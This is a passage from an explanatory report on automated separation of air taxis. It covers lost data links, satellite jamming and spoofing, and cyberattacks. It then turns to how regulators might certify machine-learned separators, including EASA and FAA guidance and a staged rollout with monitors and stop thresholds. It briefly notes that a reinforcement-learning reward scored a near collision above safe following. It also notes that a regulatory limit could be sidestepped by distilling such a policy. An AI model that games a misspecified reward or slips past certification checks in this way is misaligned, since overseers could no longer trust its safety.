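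Boeing would replace fixed reserves with "performance-based reserves", which depend on how accurately the operator can predict energy use, the wind and the location of alternative landing sites. This could save weight on predictable flights. But the example shows that the right reserve also depends on how many other aircraft might divert at the same time, and Boeing gives no figure or method for calculating one. SkyGrid leaves diversion procedures to future work. Nobody has yet said who would pay for pads and parking spaces kept free for emergencies, or in what order aircraft should land when their battery levels differ.

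### A data link or the ground system fails

An aircraft that loses its link stops answering messages. Boeing treats this as a contingency and would store emergency procedures in each flight's operational intent, so that others would know what the aircraft is likely to do. Instrument flights already have a similar arrangement. A pilot who loses radio contact in cloud normally continues along the last assigned route, so controllers can predict the flight and clear a path.

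The concepts don't specify how long an aircraft must be out of contact before its link counts as lost, or whether it should then continue, turn back or land at the nearest site. The Dallas simulation flagged a flight after ten seconds without a position report, in which time an air taxi at 120 knots flies about 620 metres. Boeing requires every automated flight to be able to switch to instrument or visual rules. A pilot on board could make that switch, but a pilotless aircraft without a link cannot ask a controller for an instrument clearance.

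An aircraft stops receiving instructions whether it has lost its link to the ground system or the ground system itself has failed. It must be able to distinguish the two, because only a working ground system can clear other traffic out of the aircraft's way. A separate broadcast showing that the ground system is still working would help, but neither Boeing nor SkyGrid specifies one.

Boeing lists the loss of the traffic management service among the disruptions its concept must handle, but in Class X that service also chooses the response to disruptions. Aircraft would therefore need to carry a response that works without it. Boeing thinks self-separation may be enough in light Class X traffic but considers a central system necessary in dense traffic. Controllers couldn't take over fifty air taxis either, because the FAA's rule of thumb limits a whole sector to 18 aircraft.

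Choi and colleagues offer their Bay Area simulations as an early guide to what happens when a central system fails in crowded airspace. They tested no more than 16 aircraft, all with working sensors, and some still came too close. They also didn't simulate the handover, when aircraft spaced for central control would suddenly have to separate themselves.

Responsibilities during such failures are also unsettled. NASA's *Airspace Automation Flight Tabletop Exercise* describes how the agency and seven companies talked through a passenger flight, including emergencies, to test which tasks belonged to the operator, the service providers and FAA controllers. They did so partly because the FAA's first concept had left the PSU's role in data exchange unclear. SkyGrid and Eve Air Mobility still say the industry must define who is responsible for what during disruptions.

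### Jammed navigation and independent surveillance

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so receivers usually report that they have lost their position. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal. Either can also corrupt the positions that aircraft broadcast to each other and to the ground system.

This is the main reason SkyGrid wants independent surveillance, such as ground radar. Radar measures an aircraft's position without relying on the aircraft's satellite receiver, so the ground system can compare the radar and broadcast positions and reject a false one. Radar can also detect aircraft that don't broadcast. SkyGrid would keep the broadcasts because, once radar has confirmed them, they make the combined picture more accurate and update it more often.

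Radar can't reveal a false satellite position that is 60 metres off if its own error can reach 100 metres. In a city, buildings may also hide low aircraft from radar, so one radar may not be enough. SkyGrid leaves the required radar performance to future work. The concepts don't specify how far apart aircraft should move when satellite navigation fails, or how aircraft that can't follow the route accurately should reach a vertiport.

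SkyGrid wants collision avoidance on board the aircraft because it has only seconds to act, too little time to wait for a ground computer, and must work even when that computer has failed or given a wrong instruction. The onboard system's transponder queries would still work when satellite navigation is jammed, but only with aircraft that have working transponders. The system might also give no instructions near the ground, as in the Potomac collision. SkyGrid says researchers still need to find out how often it would give needless alerts on closely spaced routes.

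### Cyberattack

An attacker might send false instructions, alter traffic data or shut down the ground system. The attack could look like an ordinary fault at first, or go unnoticed until aircraft begin to respond. Attacks undermine safety calculations that treat faults as independent, because an attacker who can cause two faults will cause them together, probably at the busiest hour.

Boeing says the whole surveillance chain, from sensors to data processors and links, must be reliable enough for safety-critical use, and that designers must consider spoofing and jamming. SkyGrid calls for secure links between the ground system, aircraft and controllers. The subtitle of SkyGrid and Eve Air Mobility's paper includes "Comprehensive Cybersecurity", but the paper is mostly about traffic management and covers little on security beyond the need to protect data that uncrewed aircraft use for decisions.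 None of these documents specifies how an aircraft would check that an instruction is genuine.

Attackers could target the safeguards. A false report of an intruder might make the ground system move a line of air taxis to avoid an aircraft that doesn't exist. If every monitor reacts to suspicious data by switching to its backup, an attacker can force a whole fleet off its routes without taking control of any aircraft. Independent radar would make both attacks harder, unless the attacker could also access the radar's data.

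The concepts also don't specify who could order a compromised network to shut down, or how engineers would confirm that it was safe to restart. A shutdown would stop new departures, but aircraft already in the air would still need separation and a place to land, and nobody could trust the ground system that normally assigns landing slots.

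## Approving the system and bringing it into service

A regulator must approve an automated separation system before anyone's safety depends on it. Regulators have long approved flight software by making developers account for every line of code, which doesn't work for a learned policy. European and US authorities are now writing extra requirements for machine learning, starting with functions much less dangerous than keeping air taxis apart.

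### How regulators approve aviation software

The FAA and EASA accept a standard called DO-178C for software on board aircraft. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed it in 2011. DO-278A is the matching standard for ground systems, and would be the natural starting point for SkyGrid's central computer. The developer works out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

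| Worst effect of failure | Level in the air | Closest ground level | Objectives in the air | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophic | A | AL1 | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous | B | AL2 | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | AL3 | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | AL5 | 26 | No set amount of code |
| None | E | AL6 | 0 | Nothing |

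Developers derive detailed software requirements from the requirements for the aircraft, then write code to meet them. They record the links between these steps so that an auditor can trace any line of code back to the requirement it meets, and any requirement to its code and tests.

A requirement might call for a warning when two aircraft are less than 3 nautical miles apart and their heights differ by less than 1,000 feet. At level C, one test with both conditions true may be enough, because it runs both the comparison and the warning. Level B also needs a test in which no warning sounds. Level A needs three tests, to show that either a safe distance or a safe height difference alone prevents the warning. Engineers write such tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

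Regulators trust DO-178C level A software with functions whose failure would be catastrophic because people wrote it to explicit requirements and other people checked their work. The standard doesn't produce a failure rate, and nobody runs the software for a billion hours before installing it.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network runs on a short program of loops that multiply and add, which engineers can trace to requirements fairly easily. But the network's behaviour comes from the numbers those loops read, and nobody can trace any one of those numbers to a specific requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that the usual coverage check loses its value because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage and still reveal almost nothing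 about how the network behaves on other inputs.

They also point out that developers train networks on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. Converting the network to run on a small flight computer can change its output slightly, so tests of the original don't automatically apply to the converted version.

Reinforcement learning adds another gap, because no document connects a written requirement to the network's weights. A developer can require that aircraft stay 500 metres apart and test the whole system against that. The reward is the closest thing reinforcement learning has to a written requirement, and in the Frisco experiment it gave a near collision a higher score than steadily following another drone at 300 metres.

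A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Its gap analysis, published by SAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why developers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI and what a replacement would have to address.

### Europe's guidance and rules

EASA has tried to define what it expects of AI systems before approving many of them. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts them into levels by how much they leave to people. The examples on the right apply these levels to separation.

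| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Counts close encounters after the flights |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | Suggests a speed change to a controller |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Sends the speed change while a supervisor watches |
| 3 | Acts with limited or no human intervention at the time | Separates dense traffic by itself |

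A separator classified as Level 2 could in practice operate at Level 3. In the 24-second Class X example, a supervisor would have little time to overrule a bad instruction. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

In place of line-by-line tracing, EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance. The developer

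1. defines the conditions in which the network has to work;
2. collects data that represent those conditions, and documents their quality;
3. trains the network, recording the data and settings behind each version;
4. tests it on separate data and puts a numerical limit on how much worse it could do in new situations;
5. freezes it and shows that the installed copy behaves like the trained one.

The fourth step is hard to carry out at the low failure rates aviation requires. If a network makes no errors in a million independent test cases, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on its error rate, provided that the mix of cases is the same in service as in the test. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also has no fixed data set, because it creates its own data by acting in a simulator. The developer would therefore have to show that the simulator is representative.

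According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on examples with known answers (supervised learning), and not in level A or B components. But in June 2026, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August. EASA didn't mention any change to the limit on critical functions in its announcement.

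A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of the 239-page proposal. The proposal includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the job of a watchful human. The monitor in a run-time assurance design might fill that role. The proposal would also let a developer drop one assurance level if the AI makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. A separator whose undetected mistakes could cause a collision would therefore not qualify.

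The concept papers are guidance, though EASA already applies the first two to individual certification projects through special conditions. Formal rulemaking is slower. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA gave its Asia-Pacific counterparts a list of recent work that included only the first proposal, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as still moving toward requirements for specific domains.

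### A joint standard that stops at level C

The committee that wrote the gap analysis is also writing a standard to fill the gap, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, as well as ground systems. Developers would treat the network and the data processing around it as one unit, and the new requirements would apply inside that unit while existing standards applied outside it.

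The first issue of the standard leaves out most of what a learned separator would need. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation, it covers only supervised learning in networks that stop learning before they enter service, up to level C in the air and AL3 on the ground. If the hazard analysis gives a higher level, the developer can't use the standard. It also excludes information security and human factors, although false position reports and inattentive supervisors are two of the likelier causes of a separator's failure.

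The committee began work in 2019. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A second issue is meant to cover reinforcement learning, but the committee doesn't plan to finish its analysis of what that would require until June 2027.

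EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support the agency's own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work and gives too little guidance on evaluating the finished network. The FAA's objection matters more for a separator, because a careful process can still produce a policy that turns an aircraft into an intruder's path.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

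The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as "applications-first", sets out principles and leaves the detailed requirements to emerge from real projects. The FAA would use existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate, begin with narrow and less critical functions, and gain early experience in lower-risk settings such as cargo or experimental flights. The roadmap also distinguishes *learned* AI, which developers freeze before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service, and the first approvals are for learned AI.

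A developer with a new kind of system negotiates an issue paper, which records how the developer will show compliance. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose the network as a level D trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA agreed to the method without relaxing the usual level D requirements.

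Collins's network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could compare its outputs with that algorithm's. The ACAS Xu networks can be checked the same way, because each imitates part of a table. A policy trained by trial and error to separate twenty aircraft has no set of correct answers to compare against, and its developers want to use it mainly in traffic for which nobody has written one. The Collins approval is therefore a weak precedent for a learned separator, even apart from the difference in level.

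The FAA has also told companies what it wants to know about a finished network. Developers would set requirements for its accuracy, its expected error on new data and the confidence in that estimate. They would also have to show how it behaves outside its intended conditions, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and how much a small change in an input alters the output. The last requirement is well suited to separation because it might have exposed the sudden reversal of turns that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu networks.

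The FAA's research report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and for more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project it describes ended in September 2024, but nobody has yet published the kind of standard it recommends.

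Bezzecchi and colleagues want EASA and the FAA to accept each other's findings, because certifying a product twice takes time and money. All three work for manufacturers that would benefit. Their argument is persuasive for an altitude adviser. For the first learned separator, two reviews might be worth the expense, because EASA looks more closely at the learning process and the FAA at the result.

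### What would pass today

Neither EASA nor the FAA currently has a way to approve a learned policy as the only means of keeping passenger aircraft apart. Such a policy needs assurance level A because its failure could be catastrophic. EASA excludes levels A and B for now, and its proposed guidance on reinforcement learning is not final. The FAA has no formal ban, but it has no agreed method for approving this kind of function, and under its own principles it should start with less critical ones.

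A developer might have a better chance of approval by pairing the policy with a verified monitor and backup. Existing safety standards let designers assign a lower assurance level to one component if an independent component at level A prevents its errors from becoming catastrophic. The policy could then perhaps be level C. EASA gives no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system, so the developer would have to prove that the monitor is independent. The monitor would also have to work in dense traffic, which nobody has demonstrated.

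The restriction to supervised learning is easier to get around formally. A developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning and then train a second network to copy it, using the first network's decisions as the known answers. The second network would be trained by supervised learning, but its tests would show only how accurately it copied the first. A regulator should still ask for evidence that the original decisions were safe.

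A separator that keeps learning in service would not be approved under either approach or the joint standard. Its test results would apply to a version that no longer existed, and aircraft that learned from different flights might begin to behave differently. Developers can get much of the benefit by collecting data in service, retraining on the ground and submitting the result as a new version. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that under EASA's guidance even a change of computer or development tools requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid.

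### Approving a private traffic service

Before a private company may run approved software as a service, it also needs competent staff, a secure network, and enough money to stay in business while aircraft depend on the service.

The proposed US drone rules would let the FAA certify such companies as automated data service providers, which compare operators' flight plans and check that drones keep to them. Part 146 would cover this certification, and Part 108 would govern the flights. Neither part was in force in early December 2026, because the final rule was still under review. Until it takes effect, the FAA accepts services case by case, as it has for the delivery companies sharing airspace near Dallas.

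Part 146 would help an air taxi network only indirectly. As proposed in August 2025, the drone rule covers uncrewed aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) at or below 400 feet, with no passengers. The main services under Part 146 also belong to the planning layer, whereas a Class X provider would send instructions to aircraft in flight. In *The Advanced Air Mobility National Strategy* (2025), the Advanced Air Mobility Interagency Working Group says the FAA will need to develop a new regulatory framework for private systems that take on air traffic control responsibilities. It recommends starting with research into what roles the companies providing those systems should have.

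In the EU, national authorities already certify U-space providers based in their own countries, and EASA certifies those based outside the EU. An applicant must show that its systems are secure and reliable, that it has insurance and a contingency plan, and that its business plan can sustain the service for at least 12 months. These conditions suit an air taxi service well, because a corridor would close if its provider went bankrupt or its provider's computers failed. But a U-space certificate covers services such as flight authorisation and traffic information, and doesn't make the provider responsible for separating passenger aircraft.

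European law treats separation equipment more strictly. Since 2023 it has required EASA to certify ground equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart. A Class X computer would do a similar job without the controller, and it isn't clear how the law would apply to it. EASA lists the regulations on ground equipment, air traffic services and U-space among those affected by its AI rulemaking, in what appear to be the terms of reference for that work. A European provider that used a learned separator would therefore probably face AI requirements under several of these regulations.

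### Introducing the separator in steps

Neither regulator appears to have published a plan for bringing a learned separator into service. The FAA's preference for starting with less critical functions, EASA's levels, and Wing and colleagues' proposal to begin with wide spacing suggest the following order.

| Step | Who keeps the aircraft apart | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on departure and arrival times | Pilots and controllers | Bad advice has at most a minor effect, and users reject it in simulator trials |
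| Shadow operation | Pilots and controllers | The live data are reliable, and no instruction can reach an aircraft |
| Light traffic under close supervision | The separator, with people ready to take over | Shadow results agree with simulation, the backup works in flight tests, and people can take over all the traffic |
| Wider use | The separator | Measured failure rates agree with predictions, and aircraft can stay apart and land if the separator stops |

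Advice on timing is a sensible first use because pilots and controllers would still separate the aircraft if the advice were poor. The trial should measure whether they notice poor advice. Testers can insert bad recommendations in a simulator and count how many the staff accept. If the staff accept more of them as they get busier, they are already leaving decisions to the system that they are supposed to make themselves.

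In shadow operation, the separator receives live traffic data and computes instructions, but only logs them. Developers learn how often data arrive late, how long each response takes, and how often the traffic falls outside the conditions they trained it for. They can also compare the separator's instructions with what pilots and controllers did. Where the two differ, they have to use a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the separator's instruction.

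The first networks will produce few conflicts. The four-site network in Dubai might have about 230 flights a day. If each lasts 12 minutes, that is about 16,800 flight hours a year, or 1,680 conflicts at the illustrative rate of 0.1 per hour. If the separator proposed a good solution to every conflict, a year of shadow operation would still show only that it misses fewer than 1 in 560. The illustrative target was 1 in 20 million. Shadow operation is therefore mainly a way to correct the simulator, and a regulator shouldn't accept a year without misses as proof of safety.

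When aircraft begin to follow the separator's instructions, there should be no more of them than people can take over. By the FAA's rule of thumb, a controller can handle about 13 aircraft in a corridor that takes eight minutes to cross, and probably fewer if they are air taxis. A controller also can't safely take over aircraft that are half a nautical mile apart. At the 3-mile radar minimum, a 16-mile track holds five or six aircraft and carries 40 an hour. That is more than the Dubai network would need, so the first networks could stay at this step for years without losing business.

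Beyond that limit, no controller could take over if the separator failed. The operator would have to show that the aircraft can stay apart on their own and that each has somewhere to land, first in simulation and then in rehearsals with real aircraft at wide spacing. Changing one thing at a time would also be wise, because if traffic rises, spacing shrinks and supervisors leave in the same month, nobody will know which change caused a problem.

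The FAA decided to use SMART nationally before the end of the evaluation that members of Congress expected. That decision is a warning against letting schedules determine when a system advances. A separator should move to the next step when it has met safety criteria set in advance, however long that takes.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues worked on *HUCAN*, a European project on certifying highly automated air traffic systems. They argue that approval should become a continuous process that begins with the first designs. They would track the technology's technical readiness separately from its readiness for users, so an automated separation system that performs well but confuses its supervisors would go back for redesign. Their assessment methods don't include any for learning assurance, and they say the framework still needs testing on multiple use cases.

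### Measures to watch and reasons to stop

EASA suggests that regulators ask an applicant how it will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For a separator, the operator could record the smallest distance in every encounter, the slowest responses, the size of position errors, and each time the monitor or a supervisor overrides an instruction. These data accumulate much faster than collisions occur, so the operator can notice a change sooner.

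The operator can set a warning threshold with a simple calculation. If the safety case predicts one monitor takeover per 1,000 flight hours, the operator expects ten in 10,000 hours. If the prediction is right, the chance of 18 or more is only about 1.4%, so 18 takeovers would be a good reason to stop adding traffic and investigate. Checking the count every week raises the chance of a false alarm, and the threshold should allow for this.

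The number of new conflicts that each manoeuvre creates, *k*, deserves the same attention because it can reveal a problem before traffic grows. Suppose *k* is 0.3 and rises in proportion to traffic. Each initial conflict now leads to an average of 1.4 conflicts, including itself. That total would rise to 2.5 if traffic doubled and to 10 if it tripled. An operator that watched only losses of separation might see nothing wrong until traffic had tripled.

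Some events should halt expansion the first time they happen, such as a wrong instruction that neither the separator nor the monitor detects. Another is a single fault that disables both the separator and its backup, because the safety calculation depends on such faults being extremely rare. The operator should also stop expanding if traffic or weather regularly falls outside the approved conditions, even if every flight has been safe, because the evidence no longer covers the conditions in which the aircraft are flying.

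Somebody must be responsible for acting on the safety data. Before the Potomac collision, the FAA kept the helicopter route in place despite radar records of close encounters. An approval could avoid this by requiring the traffic limit to drop automatically when a safety measure crosses its threshold, and to stay lower until the regulator agrees to restore it. Traffic should be reduced by holding departures, because aircraft already in the air still need the automated separation system.

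A retrained policy should return to shadow operation before it replaces the old one. It can run on the same live traffic as the version in service, and engineers can examine every case where the two disagree. This takes less time than starting again.

### The dates in the US national strategy

The US strategy of December 2025 sets initial operations by 2027 as its first goal. Pilots and controllers can separate those flights, so the goal does not require approval of a learned separator. Regulators could use the period to collect traffic data and perhaps try advisory tools.

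The 2030 goal includes efficient low-altitude traffic management as well as wider service. That date would be ambitious for even light traffic under an automated separator, because the rules for private providers have to come first and shadow operation can't begin until a network is operating. A conventional separator with written rules has a better chance of meeting it than a learned one, because its developers can already use DO-178C and DO-278A.

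The 2035 goal includes fully autonomous flight in places where labour is scarce or conditions are harsh. An autonomous cargo aircraft in a remote area may meet little other traffic, so a country could achieve this goal without automating separation over a city. The strategy places the mature, high-volume system at 2035 or later.

The working group also writes that comprehensive methods for validating fully autonomous aircraft don't yet exist, and that some human oversight will probably remain necessary. It proposes a joint government and industry roadmap for autonomy, which could start from a military guidebook on testing AI systems. It lists "how (or if)" virtual testing can be useful as an open question. Nearly all the evidence about a learned separator's failure rate depends on virtual testing, so the later dates don't matter unless that question is first answered favourably.

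Standards may take just as long. If the joint committee meets its new deadline, its first issue will have taken more than seven years and will only go up to level C. If the second issue takes seven years from the reinforcement learning analysis due in June 2027, it will appear in 2034, leaving about a year to certify a separator before the 2035 milestone. The committee might work faster now that it has settled its basic concepts, but it hasn't yet agreed on guidance for level A or B, even for supervised learning.
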